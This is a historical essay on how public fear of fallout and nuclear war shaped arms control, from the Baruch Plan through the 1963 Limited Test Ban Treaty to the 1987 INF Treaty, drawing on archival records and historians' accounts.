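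Alarm over Bravo probably helped persuade the government to study a moratorium, but didn't persuade it to accept one. Officials responded instead with steps that allowed testing to continue. Graham credits public opinion with Eisenhower's announcement that the United States would not build bigger hydrogen bombs, with new scientific studies of fallout, and with the appointment of Harold Stassen as a disarmament adviser of cabinet rank.

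### The 1956 campaign

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. He either called for the United States to stop alone or failed to make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Eisenhower, who had access to the State Department's confidential polls, attacked the proposal as one-sided and insisted on strict verification. His running mate, Richard Nixon, called any restriction on testing "a fearful risk," according to a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books.

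Most people who wrote to Stevenson or the White House about testing supported the proposal, but they poorly represented the electorate. During the campaign, Soviet leaders further hurt Stevenson's chances by calling for an immediate end to tests. Eisenhower won 41 of the 48 states.

Graham argues that Stevenson delayed a treaty by undercutting officials who had begun to work toward a bilateral ban in September 1956. If so, the delay was short, because in May 1957 Eisenhower told Stassen to seek European support for a moratorium. A month later he was inclined to accept a Soviet proposal to stop testing for two or three years. Scientists from the AEC talked him out of it, partly by turning the fear of fallout into a new reason for the weapons laboratories to keep testing. They argued that they needed more tests to develop a "clean" bomb that would produce little fallout.

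### The conference of experts and the moratorium

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests. According to Burr and Montford, Dulles told a group of advisers in April that the United States could lose major allies if it did nothing, and asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States." Stopping also looked unlikely to do much military harm. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had just concluded that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, and that a ban could be verified.

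That summer American, British, Soviet and other scientists met in Geneva, at the Conference of Experts, to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They compared four methods: sampling the air for radioactive material, listening for sound waves, recording tremors in the ground, and picking up electromagnetic signals. They concluded that about 170 monitoring stations could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground tests as small as five kilotons. They left open who would staff the stations and who would decide when to inspect the site of a suspicious tremor.

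On August 22, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He had told Lewis Strauss two days earlier that the AEC's position offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." The three governments hurried through a last round of tests before talks opened on October 31.

*The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004) attributes the American halt in testing to public pressure. It quotes Eisenhower's exasperated remark that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is!" The records largely support this account, since Dulles and Eisenhower both treated world opinion as a reason to stop. But Bethe's findings had made it easier to give in.

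Opinion abroad also helped prolong the moratorium. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but he did not do so. In March 1960 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to ban all but small underground tests, provided that both sides also suspended the small ones while they studied how to detect them. The AEC and the Defense Department objected to any suspension without controls. Eisenhower agreed to a one-year suspension anyway, saying he "could not stand out against some kind of reasonable solution." He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On May 1 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement in Paris disappeared.

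### The return to testing, 1961 to 1962

President Kennedy faced conflicting pressures from American and foreign opinion on nuclear testing. In July 1961, a Gallup poll found Americans two to one in favor of testing, according to the JFK Library. But Kennedy expected an angry reaction abroad, especially from neutral countries such as India. In early August, he told the National Security Council that the United States should resume testing fairly soon, but that "the UN problem is a serious one."

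Khrushchev, whose military wanted to test, ended the moratorium on September 1. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which Khrushchev rejected. After the third Soviet test Kennedy ordered underground tests, and he later explained to Stevenson, "They had spit in our eye three times." In October the UN General Assembly urged Moscow to call off the test of a 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union went ahead with it.

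Wittner cites minutes from November 1961 in which Kennedy doubted that the United States could ever test in Nevada again, "for domestic political reasons." Yet by April 1962 Kennedy had approved a series of atmospheric tests, mostly in the Pacific, with at least one planned for Nevada. Burr and Montford attribute this to advice from British and American experts that without such tests the Soviet Union could take the overall lead in two or three years, particularly in anti-missile weapons.

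Public fear affected how the government carried out the tests. Planners limited the total fission yield to reduce fallout. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, suggested approving the tests while the Soviet series was still under way, because protest might be much more severe later. Kennedy worried that someone would photograph the mushroom cloud from a test in Nevada and wanted that test moved to the end of the series.

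### Why the comprehensive ban failed

The three governments had begun negotiating a ban on all tests in 1958. The main obstacle was that seismic stations could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, but the two sides never agreed on how many visits to allow each year.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
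|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | No new offer |
| November 1961 | Still required inspections | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Asked for inspections in principle | None |

At their closest, the two governments' positions differed by only two inspections. Khrushchev believed, or said he believed, that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat in October 1962 that two to four would be enough. Dean and the interpreter both denied it. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he "would add not a single one." Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough, because the sides still disagreed about how inspections would work.

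Part of the American demand for inspections rested on a mistake. After studying underground tests held in late 1958, Air Force analysts warned that small explosions would be much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. But the analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and therefore how many tremors inspectors would have to check. In July 1959 the White House science adviser told Eisenhower that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites a year to have any real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. Soviet scientists correctly disputed the earthquake figures at the time, but the American work was so secret that the error took years to find. New research made it public in 1962, and the American demand fell to eight to ten inspections a year.

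Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could hide a test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in a very large cavity would shake the ground far less than one packed tightly in rock. If the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of 200, a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. A 10-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters. Few officials thought this practical, but nobody could show that the theory was wrong.

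American officials disagreed about how certain they had to be of catching violations. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system if the risk of getting caught would deter cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an airtight one. According to Graham, a private survey of senators in the spring of 1963 found that a comprehensive ban would fall ten votes short. So Kennedy might have lost in the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted the American number of inspections, and accepting three would probably have lost Kennedy more votes.

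Khrushchev feared inspections partly because, as he later wrote, inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position." He also called inspections a cover for spying. That suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower and his advisers had privately valued a treaty partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

### What changed in 1963

A treaty that left out underground tests would avoid the inspection problem. The United States had suggested one in 1959, 1961 and August 1962. The Soviet Union had proposed a similar treaty in November 1961, but with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests. In 1963, Khrushchev stopped insisting on a halt to underground tests, and he said so publicly in East Berlin on July 2.

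The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the usual explanation for the treaty, frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, who then took up the test ban again in private letters. But the crisis can't explain why the West offered a limited treaty, because the West had made that offer two months earlier. The crisis also didn't quickly change Khrushchev's position on underground tests. He continued to reject a limited treaty until late spring 1963, and in April Kennedy's advisers saw little prospect of any agreement.

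China's break with Moscow fits the timing better. Chinese and Soviet officials began bitter talks in Moscow on July 5, ten days before the American and British negotiators arrived. China was preparing to test its first bomb and opposed the treaty. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to show up the Chinese as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject." Such a plan could work only because many people around the world feared fallout.

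Kennedy thought a test ban might isolate China even if it did not stop the Chinese bomb. He told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union also wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to improve relations with the West, which would allow it to spend less on defense. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under Kennedy, later argued that the same pressures had led Khrushchev first to put missiles in Cuba and then to accept the treaty. These are all American interpretations of Soviet behavior, so it's hard to say which motive mattered most.

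Kennedy's speech at American University on June 10 improved the mood. He called for an end to the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet press printed it. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of the antinuclear group SANE, had carried messages between the two leaders and contributed some of the speech's wording. But Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed to hold high-level talks before the speech.

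When the talks opened on July 15, Harriman and his British colleague first asked for a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspections, and the negotiators moved on to the limited treaty. The remaining disputes had little to do with fallout. Khrushchev wanted a nonaggression pact between the two military alliances, and the Western governments promised to consult their allies about one. The Americans wanted a withdrawal clause, which they needed to win over the Senate.

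Public opinion did influence one detail of the treaty. The United States had wanted to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a new Panama Canal. Khrushchev objected that world opinion would not understand a test ban that permitted explosions, and the negotiators dropped the idea.

### Winning the Senate

Kennedy kept Congress out of the negotiations and then worked hard for its votes. He wanted senators from both parties at the signing in Moscow, and he kept Stevenson away. Starting in October 1962, Cousins had organized about 30 groups to lobby for a test ban. Until late spring 1963, Graham notes, their publicity did not stress that a ban would bind the Soviet Union too.

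Most Americans had favored a test ban agreement for years, but the Senate was divided. The JFK Library nevertheless credits Kennedy with convincing both "a fearful public and a divided Senate." Kennedy's pollster, Louis Harris, and the commercial polling firms began asking about a bilateral treaty in detail only after negotiators initialed the text on July 25. Their polls found support ranging from about 60 to more than 80 percent.

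The Joint Chiefs of Staff were a greater danger to the treaty than the public was. In April they had argued that the United States could stay ahead only by testing "in all environments," and their opposition would have doomed the treaty in the Senate. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara went through the text with them point by point over several days. On August 12 they agreed to support it on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

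- The government would run an "aggressive" program of underground tests.
- It would maintain strong weapons laboratories.
- It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly.
- It would get better at detecting other countries' tests.

The third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. The safeguard was much like the "ratification premium" that Kreps and colleagues describe, except that Kennedy made the concession to the military instead of to a senator. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that the treaty would probably raise the military budget. Senator George McGovern, who supported the treaty, complained that a casual observer might think the Senate was approving it to speed up the arms race.

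On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Graham argues that the new polls persuaded likely opponents that a fight would not help them politically. He counts 23 senators who had regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, so only about a dozen more votes would have been needed to block the treaty. The polls probably helped, but senators saw them in the same weeks that they learned of the Chiefs' support, so the vote can't show which mattered more.

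### Testing after the treaty

The treaty ended most fallout because the three countries that had produced nearly all of it stopped testing above ground, but it did not reduce American testing. In April 1970 the AEC gave The New York Review of Books its count of announced tests before and after the treaty. The table shows those figures beside Burr and Montford's counts of atmospheric tests.

| Tests | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
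|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 231 from 1953 to 1958 alone | None |
| Atmospheric tests by China and France | Not counted here | 73, the last in 1980 |
| US tests of all kinds, as announced | 98 | 210 by April 1970 |
| Soviet tests of all kinds, by the AEC's count | 126 | 3 confirmed and 35 probable by April 1970 |

The AEC's figures are too low because it did not announce every test. Burr and Montford put the number of American tests at close to 200 by September 1961, about twice the AEC's figure for the whole period before the treaty. The AEC's figures for the period after the treaty are also too low, since a Swedish research institute detected about twice as many Soviet tests in that period as the AEC reported.

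Even so, American testing clearly sped up. The 210 announced tests after the treaty averaged more than 31 a year, compared with about 12 a year before it, through September 1961. If all of the roughly 200 tests the two countries held in 1961 and 1962 had been American, the average before the treaty would still have been only about 22 a year.

Underground tests also helped the United States develop missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, which greatly increased the number of targets it could hit. The 1970 essay therefore calls the treaty a "bonanza for the military."

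The treaty has lasted, though Graham finds that both countries many times broke its rule against underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. He thinks critics of arms control did not make an issue of the violations because the treaty was popular. They also had less reason to complain than critics of other treaties, since the safeguards had given them most of the testing they wanted.

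### Three explanations of the treaty

Wittner mainly credits public pressure for the treaty. He quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who said it "was achieved primarily by world opinion." Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser, gave most of the credit to two antinuclear groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Both men were close to the decisions, so their views carry weight, although they spoke in hindsight. The records also support Wittner on why the United States joined the testing moratorium and why Kennedy was slow to leave it.

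Wittner's explanation fits the timing less well. Fallout had worried people since 1954, and protest was well under way by 1958. Yet the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 despite world opinion, and the United States followed in 1962. Public pressure better explains why governments kept returning to the test ban than why they finally agreed in July 1963.

Graham thinks the campaigners were partly to blame for the treaty's limits. He argues that they hid how many Americans wanted a ban that bound both sides by focusing on fallout and on a testing halt the United States might make alone. Kennedy learned of this support too late, from crowds' responses to his speeches, and several of his advisers believed he then regretted not getting a comprehensive ban.

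Kennedy may well have underestimated public support, but the records suggest a different origin for the limited treaty. In January 1959, John McCone, then the AEC's chairman, pressed for a ban on atmospheric tests alone because of new doubts about detecting underground ones. Dulles called this politically impossible. He said "public relations" required the United States to keep seeking a comprehensive ban, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept American terms. Public pressure was therefore one reason the United States was still pursuing a comprehensive ban at that point.

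Better polling would not have changed Khrushchev's mind about inspections. For Graham to be right, Kennedy would have had to accept about three inspections a year, overrule the Joint Chiefs and win at least ten more votes in the Senate. He might have tried if he had known that two-thirds of the public wanted a bilateral ban, but Graham admits it isn't clear whether he would have tried or succeeded.

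According to the 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone probably could not have produced the treaty. The essay gives more weight to the missile crisis, the quarrel with China and Khrushchev's need to cut military spending. These factors best explain the timing, because the treaty had to wait for Khrushchev to accept a ban that left out underground tests. They explain less well why Kennedy and Khrushchev turned to a test ban to ease tensions. The two leaders had been negotiating one for years, largely because of public pressure.

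Fear of fallout probably also made it easier to settle for a limited treaty. Khrushchev told the Western negotiators in Moscow that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would meet the demands of world opinion. He had good reason to think so, because those were the tests whose fallout put strontium-90 in milk.

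## Protest, polls and the missile treaty of the 1980s

The antinuclear movement of the early 1980s was much larger than that of the 1950s, and its members feared nuclear war more than fallout from tests. In 1983 it failed to stop the deployment of the missiles it most opposed. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy them, and historians disagree about how much the protests influenced the agreement.

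### Why fear returned

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding that the United States would put 572 new missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, starting in late 1983, and would meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on missiles of this range. Some of the new weapons were Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest were cruise missiles, which fly low like aircraft. Both could hit targets well inside the Soviet Union.

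The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month stalled SALT II and ended détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers during the 1970s. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 and began increasing defense spending. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a brief for Congress, calls this the largest peacetime increase. Members of the administration talked about limited and survivable nuclear war. Reagan later recalled that some people in the Pentagon "thought in terms of fighting and winning a nuclear war."

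Lowenthal and Freedman conclude that the new movement arose mainly from a growing sense that nuclear war would be terrible and was becoming more likely, perhaps because the superpowers had stopped negotiating. Supporters also objected to cuts in domestic programs and to the federal deficit, so a vote for the movement's proposal did not always reflect fear.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, who ran a disarmament institute in Massachusetts, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The proposal became known as the nuclear freeze, and voters in parts of western Massachusetts endorsed it that November. On June 12, 1982, about a million people rallied in New York. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* called it the largest demonstration in the nation's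 history. That November, freeze measures were on 28 state and local ballots, and 25 passed.

Forsberg's proposal was clearly bilateral from the start, unlike the test ban publicity that Graham criticized. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent of Americans supported freezing both arsenals at their present levels, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). But only 30 percent would support a freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength. At least 42 percent therefore supported the freeze only if it did not favor the Soviets.

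Politicians disagreed about whether a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with an advantage. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield sponsored a resolution for an immediate freeze, and its supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner sponsored a rival resolution, which Reagan endorsed. Its supporters thought the Soviet Union was ahead, so they wanted both sides to cut to equal levels before freezing. In August 1982 the House of Representatives chose this second approach by 204 votes to 202. Someone who wanted a freeze but no Soviet advantage could have supported either approach, depending on whose view of the arsenals they believed. The House passed a resolution for a freeze in May 1983, but the Senate, which Republicans controlled, did not.

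Many supporters of the freeze did not disapprove of President Reagan's nuclear policy, even though he opposed a freeze. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported a poll for an evangelical association that asked about an "immediate, verifiable freeze" by both countries. Sixty percent of evangelicals were in favor and 18 percent were opposed. Only 26 percent disapproved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms, so at least 34 percent favored a freeze without disapproving of his policy.

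The word "verifiable" made the proposal sound easier to carry out than it was. As Lowenthal and Freedman explain, each country could observe the other's missile deployments and flight tests from a distance, but production was much harder to monitor. Earlier agreements had limited launchers largely because launchers were easy to count. A freeze on production might have required the kind of inspections that the Soviet Union had often resisted.

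The administration also appealed to fear of the adversary. In November 1982 Reagan said that Soviet agents had helped instigate the freeze campaign, although the chairman of the House intelligence committee said that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that Moscow directed it. A poll for Time found that 39 percent of Americans agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. The Soviet government's stated support for a freeze, reported in NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. backs N-arms freeze*, can't have helped the campaign.

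### Protest in Europe and the zero option

West European protesters had a more immediate target than the Americans did, because NATO planned to install the missiles in their countries. Many wanted NATO to cancel the deployment whatever the Soviet Union did. Churches, unions and social democratic parties joined in, and by one estimate five million people took part in antinuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983.

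Their fear affected American policy mainly by pressuring allied governments. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a National Security Council meeting of April 30, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig had learned from British, West German and NATO leaders that they could not maintain their countries' support for the new missiles unless Washington set a date for talks. Reagan agreed to aim for the end of the year. The national security adviser, Richard Allen, had argued against giving in to European "blackmail," according to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

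The record of the meeting is good evidence that the protesters helped stop a reluctant administration from putting off the talks NATO had promised in 1979. They did not create that commitment, which came before the largest protests.

The administration then had to decide what to propose. Allen (1981), in *National Security Planning Group Meeting*, circulated an unsigned October memo recommending what became known as the zero option, under which the Soviet Union would give up all its missiles of this type and the United States would deploy none. The memo's author saw "pacifist sentiment" spreading in Europe and thought that only Britain could be relied on to accept the missiles. The author expected a sweeping offer to put the Soviets on the defensive. If they refused it, the author reasoned, a long stalemate would help NATO deploy its missiles because Europeans would blame Moscow.

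The author also had military reasons for preferring zero. A partial deal might leave the Soviet Union with 150 SS-20s while the allies lost the will to deploy anything. A complete ban would also be easier to verify, because neither side would have to work out how many spare missiles the other had hidden for reloading.

The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), a memo to the agency's director, was blunter about the politics, describing a general consensus among officials that no agreement could both satisfy the Soviets and serve American interests. The political aims of keeping allied governments supporting the missiles and convincing the public in Europe and America that Soviet intransigence was preventing a good agreement therefore came first.

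Reagan announced the zero option on November 18, 1981, at a time chosen to reach European audiences. He wrote in a memoir that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe." Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, had at first worried that the Soviets might accept. A former arms control official told Wittner that the proposal was "a formula for stalemate."

Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who was the zero option's main champion, may have had less interest in protecting the deployment than later accounts suggest. According to the CIA memo, he doubted that the allies would ever accept the missiles and thought the program made little military sense.

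The idea may have come from the protesters. Time described it as originally European. On the night of Reagan's speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken it from banners reading "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20." Burt was laughing as he said it, so the remark is weak evidence about where Perle found the idea. The evidence of motive is much stronger, because it comes from the two memos, which officials wrote in secret before the decision. Public fear led the administration to make a major arms control offer, though many of the officials behind it expected or hoped that Moscow would refuse.

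### Concessions in 1982 and 1983

Reagan began to speak differently about nuclear war soon after the freeze resolution reached the Senate. In April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and told protesters that he was with them. At the same time, his administration was fighting their proposal. Robert McFarlane, then a senior White House official, ordered officials to each make at least four public appearances against the freeze within 30 days.

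Some conservatives thought this effort was backfiring. One of them, Terry Dolan, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration," according to Wittner in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*.

Public pressure also affected the terms that the United States offered. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, warned Reagan at the end of 1982 that the allies could not withstand the opposition to the missiles unless Washington made reasonable proposals. By March 1983 Shultz had persuaded Reagan to set aside the zero option and propose equal numbers of missiles. This is more influence over the details than Knopf's research would suggest, but the Soviets did not accept the new terms, and the final treaty went back to zero.

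Talks on long-range weapons also resumed in 1982. Wittner argues that the administration needed the talks to get money from Congress for a new long-range missile, the MX. McFarlane later said that to win political support "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name." The administration eventually got 50 of the 200 missiles it wanted. But the MX also faced an objection that Lowenthal and Freedman say was unrelated to the freeze. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 to withhold money until the administration decided where to base the missile. Public pressure probably added to the difficulty the administration already had in funding the MX.

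### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to research defenses against ballistic missiles. Like fallout shelters in 1961, it offered frightened people protection without an agreement with Moscow.

There is little evidence that public pressure caused the decision. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* summarizes the account of Shultz, who warned Reagan that the president was changing basic strategy without much scientific support and without consulting the allies. Reagan went ahead anyway, hoping to announce the program before officials, Congress and the allies could block it. This looks more like personal conviction than a response to protest, although Reagan also had a political reason to offer an alternative to the freeze, which the House passed six weeks later.

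The decision to pursue SDI had some signs of a panic-driven policy, since the United States acted alone and quickly on a plan that might not work. But it was the president who was in a hurry, and the research continued for years. SDI also became the main obstacle to a missile treaty, because the Soviet Union refused until 1987 to settle the missile question separately from SDI. If fear of nuclear war contributed to SDI, it also helped delay the treaty.

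### The speech of January 1984

The first American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on them. That month ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In a speech on January 16, 1984, Reagan called for cooperation with the Soviet Union and supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms."

Wittner writes that the European demonstrations had rattled Reagan and Shultz. White House papers confirm that officials were thinking about public fear but did not believe it was justified. In a memo of January 5, in the Reagan Library's *Speech on US-Soviet Relations Background Material*, McFarlane and Michael Deaver told Reagan that his speech should correct an "unfounded fear" that the administration's policies were raising the risk of nuclear war. They advised against startling new proposals. Their message for Americans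 was that Reagan's policies had made the world safer.

The speech was also meant for Moscow. Jack Matlock, who drafted it, later said that he wanted Soviet leaders to take it seriously, and the White House sent them the text in advance. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes Reagan's diary, where he wrote that the purpose was to counter "Soviet propaganda that we are not sincere" about peace. Reagan could have been trying both to calm the public and to open talks. The documents are stronger evidence that fear affected how Reagan explained the policy than that it changed the policy.

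The election that November gave Reagan another reason to sound conciliatory. Richard Wirthlin, who planned the campaign, considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability." When Reagan met the Soviet foreign minister in September, he described his dream of a world without nuclear weapons. Reagan still won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

### The treaty of 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. He and Reagan met in Geneva that November and in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. At Reykjavik they discussed deep cuts but reached no agreement, mainly because of SDI. In late February 1987 Gorbachev offered to separate the European missiles from that dispute. According to an aide's notes, he told the Politburo, the top body of the Soviet Communist Party, that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world." Wittner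 says antinuclear activists had advised Gorbachev to do it.

Gorbachev's offer was awkward for Western governments because they had been asking for zero since 1981. Shultz wrote that going back on the American proposal "would be political dynamite." The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had never liked the zero option and had supported it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept." The British and West German governments resisted the offer, and Washington pressed them to accept it.

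Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and the Senate approved it the following May by 93 votes to 5. Much of the opposition came from Reagan's own party. Robert Dole, the Senate Republican leader, said he did not trust Gorbachev, and a conservative group called the treaty "appeasement." A president with a softer reputation might have had more trouble winning approval, as the theory of hawks and doves predicts.

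By then Americans also feared the Soviet Union less. Around the time of the signing, twice as many viewed Gorbachev favorably as unfavorably, and 60 percent thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders, according to polls cited by Goldfien. Gorbachev had also taken a more practical approach to inspections, the issue that had blocked the comprehensive test ban. Both changes made a treaty easier to ratify, even though the largest demonstrations against nuclear weapons had ended years earlier.

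### Who or what produced the treaty

Wittner concludes that Reagan and his officials made disarmament a priority because of pressure from antinuclear groups and public opinion. David Cortright, who directed SANE during the freeze campaign, also gives citizens much of the credit. President George H. W. Bush rejected this view in 1992, saying "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and crediting military strength instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine, introducing Reagan (1981) in *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise says that experts who dismissed the zero option as propaganda were wrong.

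Other explanations center on the two leaders. Goldfien argues that Gorbachev's desire for cooperation contributed at least as much to ending the Cold War as Reagan's credibility at home did. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons more than many of his officials did. In January 1986 Shultz told State Department staff to start planning for a world without nuclear weapons, adding that many in the room opposed the idea but the president did not.

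The deployment of the missiles is the hardest fact for Wittner to explain and the best evidence for people who credit NATO's firmness for the treaty. Stopping the deployment was the protesters' main demand, and they failed, although the Dutch government put off its decision until 1985. The October 1981 memo had predicted that the Soviets would never give up real missiles in exchange for "paper airplanes," and by 1987 the United States had real ones to trade. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *National Security Planning Group minutes* include the view that the Soviets feared the Pershing in particular.

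But deployment did not produce an agreement by itself. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived, and more than three years passed before Gorbachev made his offer. NATO's firmness also can't explain why the United States had proposed to give up every missile of this type. According to the 1981 documents, it did so largely because it needed to win over a frightened European public.

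At an event described in Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the retired arms control negotiator Stan Riveles called the zero option a ploy to build support for the missiles. He agreed that officials responded to the movement every day, but said they were also trying to shape public opinion. The historian David Patterson called the movement only one of several important influences. Riveles's account fits the secret memos better than the view that officials simply gave way. Still, an insincere offer can commit a government if the other side accepts it.

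The treaty's date is another problem for Wittner, because the American movement lost momentum after 1983, as news coverage fell and Mondale lost, and the treaty came four years later. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer argues that movements against nuclear weapons decline when governments seem to be dealing with the danger, so a movement can fade because it has had some effect. That may well have happened after Reagan softened his tone and talks resumed in 1985. But the argument is hard to test, because both a growing movement and a shrinking one can count as influential.

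What leaders said in 1987 is better evidence. Gorbachev and Shultz both mentioned public opinion when they explained their choices, even though the largest marches were over. Gorbachev did not have to worry about Soviet voters, so this influence came mainly from abroad. He may also have cited world opinion to persuade colleagues to accept something he already wanted for other reasons.

Meyer warns that officials rarely give protesters credit, which makes memoirs a poor guide to a movement's influence. Reagan officials who admitted that protest had affected them are therefore more believable than activists who claimed success. But many of these officials spoke years later, so the memos of 1981 are stronger evidence than the interviews.

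Gorbachev's arrival best explains the timing. Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons before 1987, and the American missiles had been in Europe since 1983, but now a Soviet leader was willing to accept zero and, eventually, to stop insisting on limits to SDI. Reagan's own views help explain why he welcomed the deal when some of his advisers and allies did not.

The protests probably mattered most in 1981, when they helped bring the United States into negotiations and led it to propose that neither side have any land-based intermediate-range missiles. Without the protests, Gorbachev might still have reached an agreement with Reagan, but Western governments that wanted to keep some of their missiles would have found it much easier to say so.

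## Comparing periods of high and low fear, 1945 to 2026

Arms control agreements did not consistently coincide with high public fear. The treaties of 1963 and 1987 both came after years of fear and protest. But governments failed to agree on controlling atomic energy in 1946, soon after Hiroshima had shown what one bomb could do, and they concluded three major agreements between 1968 and 1972, when few Americans thought much about nuclear war.

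### The Baruch Plan

After the war, many scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy. They argued that other countries would soon have bombs too and that there would be no defense against them. Some openly tried to alarm the public. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey published a magazine article called "I'm a Frightened Man."

Most Americans liked the idea of international control. Graham, who reviewed 39 national and state surveys from these years, puts early support for it between 70 and 79 percent. In March 1946 a majority favored it even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy those it had. In July, 77 percent thought an international organization should be able to punish people who tried to make nuclear weapons.

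But Americans also wanted to keep the "secret" of the bomb. From August 1945 to October 1946, at least 60 percent opposed sharing it with the United Nations or any country. When pollsters mentioned international control and sharing the secret in the same question, most people rejected the combined proposal. Any real system of control would have required sharing some knowledge, so support for the general idea was weaker than it looked.

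The scientists also only partly convinced the public of their warnings. Most people still believed that the United States could build a defense against atomic weapons. Graham adds that the scientists lost credibility because many advocates of control had opposed dropping the bomb on Japanese cities, which 85 percent of Americans approved of in August 1945. This explanation is plausible, but the polls on the secret are better evidence of what the public objected to.

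In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan at the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. Serious negotiation had ended by the end of the year.

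Graham credits public opinion and pressure from Britain with getting a reluctant administration to negotiate at all, since the main agencies involved were strongly opposed. But he thinks Washington never seriously tried to reach an agreement. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer told a colleague that Baruch and his staff had no hope of an agreement and were talking about preparing Americans for a Soviet refusal. Baruch himself wanted the talks to continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have."

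Public opposition to handing American bombs over to an international organization without waiting for other countries to act rose from 52 percent in mid-1946 to 68 percent by the end of the year. By October 1947, fewer than 15 percent thought the chances of successful negotiations were good. A more generous American offer would probably have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb. The episode supports Knopf's view that public pressure can start negotiations more easily than it can shape their outcome.

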